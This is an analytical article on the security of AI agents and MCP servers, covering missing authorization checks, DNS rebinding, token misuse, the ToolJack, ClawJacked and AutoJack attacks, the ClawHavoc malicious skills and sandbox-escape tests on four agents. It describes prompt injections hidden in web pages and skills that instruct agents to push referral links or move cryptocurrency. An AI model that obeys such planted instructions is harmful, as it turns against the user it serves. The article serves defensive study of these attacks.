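Surprisingly few servers have the cached check that gives the paper its title. Some servers with a runtime check also rely on stored state, so between 242 and 1,881 servers reuse authorization. Even the higher figure is about 35% of the classified servers, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that "most" servers work this way. Servers with no check are open to any caller, but they have no earlier approval to reuse. The study counts network communication as a sensitive operation, so this group could include servers that only fetch public web pages and may not need a check.

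Developer tools are insecure about as often as servers overall, at 52% compared with 52.7% when unclassified servers are excluded. The 46.4% overall rate includes unclassified servers. Huang and colleagues single out developer tools as particularly worrying because of the 52% rate. Developer tools also make up roughly two-thirds of the sample, and a single one often combines command execution, file access and network access, so a flaw in one can do more damage.

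More popular servers don't seem to be more secure. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of interest in a project), 43 (65%) were insecure, compared with 52% of those with 50 stars or fewer. Sixty-six is a small group, however. About 85% of the full sample has 50 stars or fewer, so the study describes the MCP servers that people write and publish, which may be quite different from the ones people use.

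In a separate, preliminary analysis, researchers examined 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars and found that 8 had authentication flaws that let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Other people had already reported two of the flaws, the maintainers of a third project had fixed theirs in the latest release, and the researchers were still working through disclosure with the remaining five. Eight of 87 is about 9%, far below 65%, but this analysis gives a better idea of the serious risk in popular software because it counted only flaws that gave an attacker control of the server.

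### Servers on a network and servers on a pipe

A missing check does harm only if the wrong program can send a call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two standard ways to carry messages. The first, which the MCP documentation calls *stdio*, is a direct channel between an agent's software and a local server that the software has started. The second is HTTP, where the server is an independent process that can handle connections from several clients, according to MCP's *Streamable HTTP* (2026).

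The script in the example can send a request to an HTTP server once it knows the address. Unless it takes over the assistant itself, it cannot send one to a stdio server that the assistant started, because the assistant's software holds the other end of the connection. Developers of stdio servers therefore have a good reason to have the server accept whatever the parent process sends.

Huang and colleagues don't report the two groups separately. Their proxy gives both the same interface during the live tests, so a stdio server that trusts its parent process can count as insecure even if nobody else could have called it. The 46.4% is best read as the share of servers that would be unsafe if a stranger could reach them. The number of reachable servers is unknown. The missing check also starts to matter if somebody puts a stdio server behind a bridge that accepts network connections.

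HTTP servers on a user's own computer often listen only on `localhost`, an address that other machines can't reach. A malicious web page can still reach them through *DNS rebinding*, even though developers may assume that listening on `localhost` keeps strangers out. After the user opens the page, the site's owner changes the numerical address behind the site's name to that of the user's own computer. The browser still treats this address as the same site, so the page can send requests to the MCP server and read the replies.

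OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that MCP's Python library did not by default stop a malicious website from calling the tools of a local HTTP server that ran without authentication. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092*, published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a similar flaw in a Go library, which the maintainers fixed in version 0.56.0. In both cases, the user only had to visit a web page for the attack to work.

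### What the specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current MCP specification of 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. HTTP servers SHOULD follow its rules, while stdio servers SHOULD NOT follow them and should take credentials from the environment instead. The specification uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations that a developer can set aside for a good reason. The study predates this version, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), which was in force when the study appeared, has the same provisions.

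If a server does support authorization, the client must include an access token in every HTTP request, and the server must validate it. The server must also confirm that it is the token's *audience*, the service for which the sign-in server issued the token. To allow this check, the client names the MCP server's address when it requests a token, and a sign-in server that supports the feature ties the token to that address.

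Suppose the user also connects her assistant to a malicious recipe server. The recipe server receives an access token with each request and tries that token on her GitHub MCP server. The GitHub server checks the token's audience, finds that it was issued for a different server, and refuses it. Without this check, one malicious server could use the tokens it receives to get into the others.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also bans *token passthrough*, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to the service behind it, such as GitHub. The server must instead get a separate token from GitHub's sign-in server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. An MCP server may be unable to read a token GitHub issued, and so can't use it to tell its clients apart. GitHub's logs may attribute requests to the wrong source,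 which makes incidents harder to investigate. If the MCP server doesn't validate tokens, a thief can also use a stolen one to send requests through it.

There is a further rule for servers that use one fixed identifier with an outside service on behalf of many clients. The guidance describes an attack that turns one client's approval into access for another:

1. The user connects her assistant through the MCP server and approves the connection at the outside service. The service leaves a cookie in her browser, which records that she has approved the MCP server.
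2. An attacker registers his own program as a client of the MCP server and sends her a link that starts a new connection, with his own return address.
3. She clicks the link. The outside service recognizes the cookie and skips its consent screen.
4. The MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for an access token and can now use her account through the server.

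The outside service asked for consent only for the MCP server as a whole, so MCP requires such a server to show its own consent page for each new client before sending the user to that service. The page must name the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the tokens.

### Would these rules close the gap?

A remote server that implements all of these measures mostly prevents unauthorized access. The script in the example has no token, so its request fails while the assistant's requests succeed. To get access, the script's author has to register it as a client and get the user's consent.

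A server that validates every caller's token can still use a single stored GitHub token for all of them. This would satisfy the audience rule and the ban on passthrough, but one customer could read another's repositories. Auth0 warned of the same mistake in token stores. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends storing other data, such as a shopping cart that lasts across several requests, under a user identifier from the verified token, so that another user can't retrieve it by guessing its name. Developers could store GitHub tokens the same way.

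The audience rule establishes which server a token is for, but not which program is using it, which is the concern in caller identity confusion. MCP's access tokens are bearer tokens, so if the script copies the assistant's token, the GitHub server will accept it. The specification calls for secure storage and recommends short token lifetimes, which reduce this risk but do not remove it.

A bigger problem is that developers can leave authorization out altogether. Huang and colleagues say that caller identity confusion "does not reflect a flaw in the MCP specification itself" and hold the developers of individual servers responsible. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) instead link identity spoofing, the first of the 38 threats in their catalogue, to the lack of mandatory authentication between clients and servers. Their view is more convincing, because an HTTP server can run every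 tool for every caller and violate at most a recommendation in the specification.

A local HTTP server MUST check the `Origin` header, in which a browser identifies the website behind a request. This check stops DNS rebinding, but a script running outside a browser can leave the header out, and the server only has to reject a header that is present and invalid. Listening only on `localhost` doesn't stop the script either, because it runs on the same machine. Authentication would stop it, but is only recommended (a SHOULD). The security guidance recommends stdio for local servers, or else an authorization token or a restricted channel provided by the operating system.

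### What it costs to bind authorization to the caller

The study proposes to fix this with a separate session for each connection. When a client first connects, it sends an `initialize` message, and the server creates a session that combines the token, the client's identity and the connection. The server then refuses any tool call from a connection without a session.

Four months later, the July revision removed the two features this design needs, the `initialize` exchange and protocol-level sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The maintainers wanted to make large services easier to run. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, so an operator can spread traffic across ordinary machines without a shared record of sessions (Model Context Protocol announcement, 2026). A draft of the Model Context Protocol also forbids servers from using earlier requests on the same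 connection to identify the client.

Each request therefore has to include evidence of the caller's identity. Clients SHOULD include their name, but a script can give the assistant's name instead of its own. The sample code in the study has a similar weakness, since it compares a stored identifier with a name that the caller supplies. A server needs evidence it can verify, which in MCP is the access token. Checking the token on every request fits the new design well and doesn't require the user's attention each time, so a scheduled task can keep running overnight.

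The user has to approve each program separately. With three assistants and four servers, that could mean twelve approvals, compared with four if each server caches its authorization and uses it for all three assistants. Some approvals may involve two screens, one from the MCP server and one from the service behind it. More prompts also give a faulty connection more chances to interrupt her work, as with the developer whose ChatGPT connector kept opening sign-in windows.

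Developers have more to build and maintain. A server that stands between many clients and one outside service needs a record of which clients each user has approved, and a consent page that an attacker can't forge or hide inside another page. *ADR-005*, a design document for an MCP server that works with the file-sharing software Nextcloud, shows what correcting an existing system can involve. The project had been passing clients' tokens through, and to stop this, its developers planned to replace two token checkers with one, add a step that exchanges the client's token for another where necessary, and accept changes that would break existing installations. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the work their remedy would take or how users would respond to it.

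In the newer method, a client identifies itself with a web address that hosts a description of the program. This proves that the program's publisher controls the address, but not which program on the user's computer is using it. A malicious program can present the real assistant's web address and ask for the authorization code to be sent to a `localhost` address where it is listening. The Model Context Protocol guidance acknowledges that the user would then see the real assistant's name on the consent screen, and that if she approved, the malicious program would receive the code.

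## Other programs running under the same user

A malicious program on the user's computer doesn't need to trick her into approving anything if it can take over an assistant she has already signed in to. Desktop operating systems do little to prevent this, because a program's permissions depend mainly on which user started it. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that a Windows program normally inherits the permissions of the account that launched it. A free utility the user installed therefore has much the same permissions as the assistant that reads her mail.

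Balassiano (2026) argued in a conference talk that this arrangement dates from a time when "same user" meant "same human". Her user account now also runs coding assistants, MCP servers and packages written by strangers, and these programs often act on whatever their settings files contain. The talk presented flaws in Docker Desktop, Lens Desktop and Claude Desktop. In each case, an attacker needed only write access to a settings file, which is less access than the next attack requires.

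### ToolJack

*ToolJack* (2026), by Jeremy McHugh of the security company Preamble, describes what a malicious program could do to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for Windows and macOS. McHugh tested the application with a Chrome extension that lets Claude read and operate the user's browser. The application and the extension communicate through a relay server. When Claude needs a list of open tabs, for example, both its request to the extension and the reply pass through the relay.

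McHugh assumed that the attacker already had a program running under the user's account that could read other applications' memory. From there he found three weaknesses:

- On both Windows and macOS, the program could obtain the credential for the user's Claude session. It needed no administrator rights, and the user saw no prompt.
- The relay checked which user a token belonged to, but not which device it came from. A token from one computer could control the Chrome extension on any other device signed in to the same account.
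- The results that the extension returned had no cryptographic signature, so Claude couldn't tell a real result from a forged one.

McHugh was able to replace the extension on the relay and answer on its behalf. In one test, the user had four tabs open, but Claude instead reported two that McHugh had invented. He could also make up the text of a page and attribute it to a well-known site. The user's browser looked normal, apart from some blank tabs, which McHugh could open without a consent prompt.

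The MCP servers in the previous section failed to verify their callers, while Claude Desktop couldn't verify who was answering it.

### What Claude refused and what it repeated

McHugh then used the false pages to try to make Claude run commands on the user's computer. Preamble reports dozens of attempts and 14 successive variants of the planted instructions, all of which Claude refused. In one variant, McHugh used a visible block of text to tell AI assistants to list the user's tabs and send data to an outside address. Claude identified the text as an attack, summarized the rest of the page and warned the user. McHugh next hid the instructions from human readers with web formatting, and later disguised them as routine publishing requirements, but Claude detected them both times.

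These results are encouraging but few. If the 14 variants had been independent trials, no successes would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 19%. They weren't independent, because McHugh kept adapting his text to get past the refusals. That makes the result somewhat more impressive, but he was one researcher testing one product, and Preamble doesn't report how often he repeated each variant. The three variants it describes in detail asked Claude to collect and send data, not to run a command. Preamble cautions that other payloads might succeed.

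Claude did repeat the false information in its summaries, presenting it to the user as fact. It had recognized the attacks by signs such as explicit orders, strings that looked like credentials, and text in the wrong style for the supposed website, and it sometimes checked a claim by searching the web. A false sales figure in a believable financial report has none of these signs.

This can also affect what an assistant does. Suppose the user has the printing firm's invoice open in a tab and asks Claude to add the due date to her calendar. If the attacker supplies a copy with a different date, Claude would enter the wrong date, because it is following the user's own request and the copy contains no suspicious instruction to refuse. If the attacker changed the bank account number instead, she could lose money.

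### Anthropic's position

According to Preamble, Anthropic praised the research but classified the findings as "Informative". In Anthropic's view, a program that can read another application's memory already has equal or greater power by conventional means. Anthropic doesn't treat the separation between programs running under the same user as a security boundary that Claude Desktop defends.

A program running under the user's account can record her keystrokes, capture her screen, read her files and insert its own code into other programs. It can show her a false invoice by altering the page in her real browser, without forging a tab. It can also read her mail by stealing the browser's credential instead of Claude's.

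Claude Desktop also has few defenses. Even if Anthropic encrypted the session credential more carefully, Claude Desktop would still need the key, and it runs with the same rights as the malicious program. Even if the key stayed hidden, the malicious program could insert code into Claude Desktop and send its requests from there. If Anthropic promised to defend this boundary, it would be promising something the operating system doesn't enforce. McHugh calls Anthropic's position reasonable and consistent with industry norms, and it is convincing for the infected computer.

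This argument is less convincing for the user's other devices. Suppose the malicious program is on her laptop, and she is also signed in to Claude in the browser on her office computer. A program that records keystrokes on the laptop can't record what she does at the office. But the laptop's session credential would give an attacker a new power, because he could use it to control the extension on the office computer, which has no malicious program on it. McHugh ran his tests on three of his own devices, and his test tool could watch and inject tabs on a remote one.

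The relay server can refuse to let a newly connected machine operate a browser in the user's office, and the malicious program has no special power over a server on the internet. Anthropic can add this protection even if it doesn't defend programs on the same laptop from each other. It could reply that ordinary infections also spread between devices. A stolen password works from anywhere, and Pentera's *AI Double Agent* (2026) shows that someone who controls a Claude account can also reach its devices through account preferences, which sync to Claude Desktop. These other routes make the relay less unusual, but they don't excuse leaving it unprotected.

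### ClawJacked

Anthropic's argument doesn't apply when the attacker has only a web page. Browsers stop web pages from reading a visitor's files or the memory of other programs, so a page that takes over a local agent gains much more access. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (February 2026) reported such an attack, now known as ClawJacked.

OpenClaw runs a *gateway*, a server on the user's computer that manages the agent's conversations, settings and connected devices. By default, it listens only on `localhost`, and it was designed to trust local connections. But browsers let any website open a *WebSocket*, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions, to a server on the visitor's machine. The gateway treated these connections as local, so it set no limit on wrong passwords and approved new devices without asking the user.

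In a demonstration, Oasis Security's researchers opened an unrelated website in a browser, and code they had placed on the site guessed the gateway's password and began interacting with the agent with full permissions. An attacker could then read the configuration and logs and list every connected device. Oasis Security says the attacker could also tell the agent to search the user's Slack history for API keys, or run commands on a connected machine. The attacker would not need a copy of the Slack token, because the agent already had access to Slack.

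OpenClaw's own advisory, which appears in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), describes the flaw that let a website take full control of a developer's agent as "serious, but conditional". The user had to open a malicious page, and the gateway had to be using a guessable password instead of the long random token that OpenClaw also supports. This is more accurate than Oasis Security's claim that any website could take control. But the conditions aren't very reassuring, because Oasis Security's code made hundreds of guesses a second, enough to exhaust a list of common passwords in under a second and a large dictionary in minutes.

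The flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) also records, affected OpenClaw up to version 2026.2.24. The project released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The gateway now checks which website a browser connection comes from, limits wrong guesses even on local connections, and no longer silently approves new devices for the browser connections involved in the attack.

The limits on guessing needed further fixes. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-41333* describes a way around them with fake device tokens, which worked until version 2026.3.31. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.25 < 2026.5.26 WebSocket Rate Limit Bypass* describes another, for login attempts from outside a browser. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.26, and VulnCheck lists the consequence as an overloaded gateway, not a takeover. A long random token is still safer than relying on the limits, because guessing one isn't practical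 at any speed a gateway can handle.

### AutoJack

In June 2026, Microsoft described a similar attack, AutoJack, on its own AutoGen Studio, a tool for prototyping agents. An agent on the developer's machine visited the malicious page, for instance to summarize it, so the developer didn't have to open the page in their own browser. Code on the page then connected to AutoGen Studio's local MCP service and made it start a program under the developer's account. Microsoft's demonstration opened the Windows calculator, but an attacker could have chosen another program.

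Three protections were missing or ineffective. One was a check that accepted only connections whose `Origin` header named the local machine. Microsoft says the agent got around this check because its browser ran locally. That explanation is puzzling, because a browser normally puts the page's own website in the header, wherever the browser runs. However, an agent that runs code outside a browser can put any origin in the header.

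Turning on sign-in for AutoGen Studio didn't help either. The sign-in check skipped the MCP service because the developers expected the service to do its own checking, but the service never did. It also had no list of approved programs, so it started any program named in a request.

AutoJack probably put few people at risk. AutoGen Studio's vulnerable MCP service never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python packages. Microsoft inspected the current release, 0.4.2.2, and did not find the service in it. The flaw affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from the main branch on GitHub after the MCP feature was added and before commit b047730.

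That commit stops the service from taking a program name from the web address that opens the connection, and requires MCP requests to pass the normal sign-in check. A developer can still run AutoGen Studio without sign-in, which leaves MCP requests unchecked. Microsoft recommends putting an authenticated proxy in front of the whole application instead of relying on its built-in settings.

### Remedies for each attack

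Preamble and Microsoft recommend several remedies between them, which would have helped in different ways:

| Remedy | Malicious program on the same computer | Stolen token used to reach other devices | Web page calling a local service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication for local services | Little help | No help | Stops most attacks |
| Device-bound tokens | Little help | Stops use from the attacker's machine | No help |
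| Signed tool results | Little help | Exposes forged results | No help |
| Operating-system credential store | Some help | Makes theft harder | No help |
| Separate account for the agent | Protects credentials kept there | Makes theft harder | Limits the damage |
| Separate virtual machine | Protects credentials kept there | Makes theft harder | Stops most attacks |

To defend against ClawJacked and AutoJack, a local service should require authentication with a secret that a web page can't guess. Microsoft advises developers not to leave a sensitive service open just because it listens on `localhost`. Authentication does much less against ToolJack, because a malicious program under the same account can usually read the secret.

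A *device-bound token* works only with a cryptographic key that stays on one device, ideally in hardware that won't release it. The server sends a fresh value for the device to sign with the key, and rejects the token if the signature is missing or wrong. The malicious program on the laptop may still be able to use the laptop's hardware to sign these values, as Claude Desktop does.

Preamble recommends device binding to stop attackers from moving between devices, but binding alone wouldn't fully stop them, because the user's infected laptop is a genuine device on her account. If the relay lets any of her devices operate the browser on any other, the malicious program can send its requests from the laptop. The relay would also need to restrict which devices can control each other, perhaps by requiring the user's approval on the office computer itself. OpenClaw had an approval step for new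 devices but waived it for local connections.

The extension could sign every tool result it returns, and the assistant would reject any result without a valid signature. Preamble points out that the MCP specification doesn't require this. Signing would expose an outsider who answers in the extension's place, as McHugh did. But a malicious program on the same computer might be able to take the signing key, or change the web page before the extension reads it. A signature also proves only where a result came from, so a genuine extension would still sign a page that contained false information.

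Credential stores are the least certain of these remedies. Operating systems provide them so that programs don't have to keep secrets in ordinary files, and Preamble recommends one with suitable access controls. Yet on macOS, the system keychain already held the key that protected the session credential, and McHugh's program obtained that key without a visible prompt. A store also stops protecting a secret once an application loads it. A program that can read Claude Desktop's memory can copy the loaded credential from there.

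### A separate user for the agent on Windows

Anthropic declines to defend a boundary between programs running under the same user. Microsoft has started to run agents under a separate user, and its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced a standard Windows account for them and a workspace with its own desktop, built on "recognized security boundaries" that Microsoft says it will defend. The two positions don't really conflict, because Windows has long enforced the boundary between accounts.

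Microsoft designed the workspace mainly to protect users from agents, and the protection has large gaps. The workspace is a preview feature, off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent can get access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders, which for many people hold most of what is worth protecting. Newer preview builds let the user choose, for each agent, whether Windows allows this access always, never or only after asking each time.

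In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* introduced a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available on 7 October. A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses that an agent needs, and MXC blocks everything else. The agent can't change the list, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*.

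MXC offers several kinds of container, which differ in whether they could stop something like ToolJack. A *process container* restricts code but runs it within the user's environment. GitHub's command-line coding agent uses one for the code that its model generates. The container can keep that code away from the user's private files, but it doesn't restrict the free utility, which runs outside the container with all the user's rights. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup in which the agent stays in the user's session and only its tool calls and code run in containers. In that setup, the agent's own credentials would be as exposed as Claude Desktop's were.

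A *session container* runs the agent under a separate Windows account with its own desktop and clipboard. If the agent's credentials also stay in that account, an ordinary program in the user's account can't read them from memory. This defense best fits the weakness McHugh exploited, but it doesn't suit every product. For example, people install Claude's Chrome extension so that Claude can work in the browser they already use. The extension would have to stay in the user's account, where a malicious program could still interfere with it.

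MXC is also very new. Microsoft warned when it published the preview that the sandboxes were still changing. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes on that preview, quotes a further warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". General availability suggests that Microsoft now has more confidence in MXC, but it doesn't commit Microsoft to defending every type of container. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and GitHub Copilot already support MXC, and support from Anthropic is planned, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026). The controls that will distinguish an agent's activity from an employee's are still to come.

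### macOS and virtual machines

Mac users have fewer ready-made options. Session containers exist only on Windows, as Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports. On a Mac, MXC provides process containers based on Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. In the preview, MXC's network proxy on macOS relied on programs to cooperate, so a hostile program could ignore it. A Mac user who wants to run her agent under another account has to set that up herself, and the agent then loses easy access to her files and browser.

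A separate account doesn't stop an agent from reaching an open local service either, because programs can normally connect to a `localhost` server whichever user started it. If the browsing agent in AutoJack had run under its own account, the malicious page could still have reached AutoGen Studio, which would have started the attacker's program under the developer's account. Microsoft therefore also recommends running AutoGen Studio itself under an account with few privileges, or in a container.

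A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own operating system and normally its own `localhost`. A web page that an agent opens inside it can't reach a service on the user's real computer just by connecting to `localhost`. Programs the user runs on the real computer can still be a threat, because a user who can start a virtual machine can often also open its files. MXC's lightweight virtual machines are still experimental.

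The agent can also run on a different computer. With Windows 365 for Agents, it uses a PC in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gives it an account separate from those of human users. The free utility on the user's laptop can't read the cloud PC's memory. But if the user gives the agent instructions from the infected laptop, the malicious utility may be able to give it instructions too.

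## Tools that share one agent process

Running an agent under a separate account can keep a free utility from reading the agent's credentials, but not the agent's own tools, which usually run in that same account. People extend OpenClaw, for example, with skills that strangers wrote. In early 2026, a skill that reported the weather could generally open the same files as one that searched mail, including those that held the keys.

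### OpenClaw's credential files

OpenClaw, once called Clawdbot, stored API keys as plain text in `~/.clawdbot/.env`. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, every skill could read every key in that file. A user couldn't allow a skill to search her Gmail without also allowing it to send mail. Deleted keys could also survive in backup copies of the file.

OpenClaw stored credentials in more places than the single file Auth0 describes. *Credentials & Secrets*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw's security, lists separate places for WhatsApp credentials, for Telegram, Discord and Slack tokens, and for language model keys. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* found OAuth tokens and API keys in several unencrypted files and recommends using the operating system's keychain instead. Spreading keys over several files adds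 little protection when one user account can open them all.

This practice predates OpenClaw. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that some MCP tools, including official servers for GitLab and Google Maps, stored long-term keys in plain-text files. Often any user of the machine could read these files.

### ClawHavoc

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills. Early in 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there, and according to Auth0 nobody reviewed the code. The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which it attributed to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc (*ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting*, 2026). Underhill (2026) reported the finding on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*.

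Koi also reported the later figure of "over 800". By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to just under 8%. Auth0 puts the share at roughly 20%, which doesn't fit Koi's numbers. Both counts cover published skills, and Koi doesn't report how many people installed them.

A typical ClawHavoc skill had professional-looking documentation and offered something popular, such as YouTube summaries or a cryptocurrency tracker. Seventeen of the skills were advertised as working with Google Workspace. The documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners couldn't open. On a Mac, it was a command to paste into the terminal, which installed Atomic macOS Stealer. This program copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency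 wallets and files, and criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* classes the attack as "ClickFix"-style trickery, in which victims run the malicious command themselves.

Of the six remaining skills, three told users to install a fake authentication tool. Two contained working code for a prediction market, with a hidden line that gave an attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. The last, `rankaj`, posed as a weather tool but read `~/.clawdbot/.env` and sent the contents to an outside address.

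Auth0 writes that ClawHavoc targeted this file "above everything else". Koi's evidence doesn't support that, because `rankaj` is the only skill it lists as reading the file directly, and Koi doesn't count `rankaj` as part of the campaign. The stealers could well have picked up the file along with everything else. Isolation between skills would have stopped `rankaj` and could have contained the two skills with the hidden line. But it wouldn't have protected a user who pasted the installer into her own terminal, because the stealer would then run under her account as an ordinary malicious program, like the one in the ToolJack tests.

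### Changes to storage and screening

By 26 February, OpenClaw's *Secrets management* (2026) described an alternative to storing keys in plain text. A settings file can contain a reference to a key, and OpenClaw looks up the key when it starts and holds it in memory. References are optional, though, and plain text still works. OpenClaw warns that the agent can still read any plaintext key in a file it can inspect. References reduce the damage only after the user has moved every supported credential and an audit command finds none left in plain text. Until then, a skill like `rankaj` could still take a key left in an old `.env` file.

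Later versions of OpenClaw remove old static API keys when they find them in a legacy file, according to a September 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Secrets and storage*. OpenClaw also recommends file permissions that let only the owner open its folder, and a dedicated account for the agent if several people share the machine. These permissions keep out other users but not a skill that runs as the owner. The same folder holds transcripts that can contain private messages and tool output. A skill that can open them can read what the mail tool returned last week without needing a credential.

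Auth0 offers a command-line program that replaces the plaintext file with a separate connection for each service. A Gmail token then works only with Google's servers, and the user can disconnect GitHub without affecting her calendar. This improves on one file of keys, but the agent searches mail by running a command, and Auth0 doesn't explain how the program would identify which skill requested the search. A malicious skill that can run commands could presumably run the mail search too.

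ClawHub responded to the February reports by having VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, and a scanner called ClawScan examine published skills. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May. Two installed Mac stealers in much the same way as ClawHavoc, and one of them had passed the automated audit. Another hid its command at the top of a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, since many scanners skip very large files. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June ClawHub added screening with NVIDIA's tools. (Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's product, so Unit 42 isn't an independent check on Koi's counts.)

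The last two skills are harder for a scanner to detect because they contained no conventional malware. One, `money-radar`, told the agent to download a list of about 60 financial products before answering any question about money, and to always use its referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing the list. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet for a scheme to inflate a token's price. Both skills worked by giving the agent instructions and did not need to steal a key.

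### The source-code audit

Skills are only part of the problem, because OpenClaw's own code decides what each skill can reach. In June, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited this code, which they call the *runtime*, in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. The runtime builds prompts, reads the model's replies, starts tools, loads skills and checks permissions. Every part of it runs with the full privileges of the user who started the agent, so a mistake in one part can expose everything that user can access.

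The researchers audited only OpenClaw, although the title refers to agents in general. They collected all 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. They could recover the vulnerable code from just before the fix for 446 of them. Maintainers and reviewers had rated 12 of these 446 flaws critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low.

To decide what to look for, the researchers followed untrusted data through the runtime and asked what could go wrong at each boundary it crossed. This gave them five classes of flaw. They then wrote detection rules for CodeQL, which Huang and colleagues had used on MCP servers, and for Semgrep, a similar program:

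| Class | Typical flaw | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Outside text enters the prompt or memory as if it were trusted | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Untrusted data ends up in a command | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | A tool reaches files outside its permitted folder | 14 | 12 |
| Network and communication | A log or error message reveals a credential | 13 | 7 |
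| Authentication and authorization | A caller gets past a missing or faulty check | 9 | 4 |

Three further Semgrep rules cover flaws in web pages. The table shows the number of rules in each class. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of flaws in each class, but they do count flaws by standard industry category. The largest categories are authorization bypass with 77 flaws, path traversal (reaching a file outside the intended folder) with 31, and command injection with 30. The missing limit on password guesses that made ClawJacked possible would belong in the table's last class.

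These flaws can defeat a protection that works correctly on its own. For example, a sandbox doesn't help if the runtime starts the tool outside it, and neither does a permission check that runs after the action. In one advisory, a folder's name went directly into the agent's main instructions, so anyone who could name a folder could give the agent instructions.

The researchers wrote their rules using the 229 advisories from before 1 April and kept the other 217 for testing. On the test set, adding the new rules to the standard ones raised Semgrep's detection rate from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. Those figures are generous because a warning anywhere in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection, so a program that raises many false alarms will score well.

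The new rules raise many false alarms. On OpenClaw's code as of 5 June, each program produced at least about 3,500 warnings. One reviewer inspected 25 from each and judged 3 of each 25 (12%) correct. The rules could help an expert decide where to look, but they don't show how many flaws remain. The historical advisories are better evidence, and they show that OpenClaw's maintainers have repeatedly had to repair the boundaries inside the agent.

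### Agents compared with operating systems

Operating systems solved a similar problem decades ago, when several people's programs first had to share one computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses this history to judge modern agents. It compares the language model to an untrusted user, the model's context to memory, and tools to the requests a user can make of the system. The runtime corresponds to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides whether to carry out those requests.

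An operating system gives each program its own memory. If a user chains programs together, each receives the output of the one before it but can't read anything else in the other programs' memory. The researchers found nothing equivalent in the four agents they studied. In each agent, all the tools put their results into one shared context, and the next tool call depends on everything in it. Some data may disappear when an agent shortens a long conversation, but none of the four had a deliberate policy for isolating one tool call from another.

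The four agents were OpenClaw; IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first; Nanobot, whose main loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code; and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. The researchers tried 16 attacks on each, restoring a clean virtual machine before every run and watching from the operating system for the forbidden action. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Some didn't apply to agents that lacked the relevant feature. The table shows successes out of the attacks that applied:

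| Attacks tested by Pirch and colleagues | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting commands or new code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Crossing between users or skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Escaping the sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unauthorized messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tampering with logs or audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
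| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Two of the sandbox attacks tried to steal a secret, one from an environment variable and one from a file in the user's home folder. Both worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and failed on the other three agents. But on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, the only agents where the researchers could try this, one skill could read a secret that another had saved to a file. NemoClaw's container keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer, but all the skills share that container.

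How well the attacks work on OpenClaw depends partly on the model. All 16 worked in the main tests, which used Qwen3.5, an open model, but only 5 worked when the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.5. They hadn't adapted their prompts to the new model, so a determined attacker would probably do better. One of the five, the leak between skills, worked with all four models the researchers tried.

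### One mail tool and one web tool
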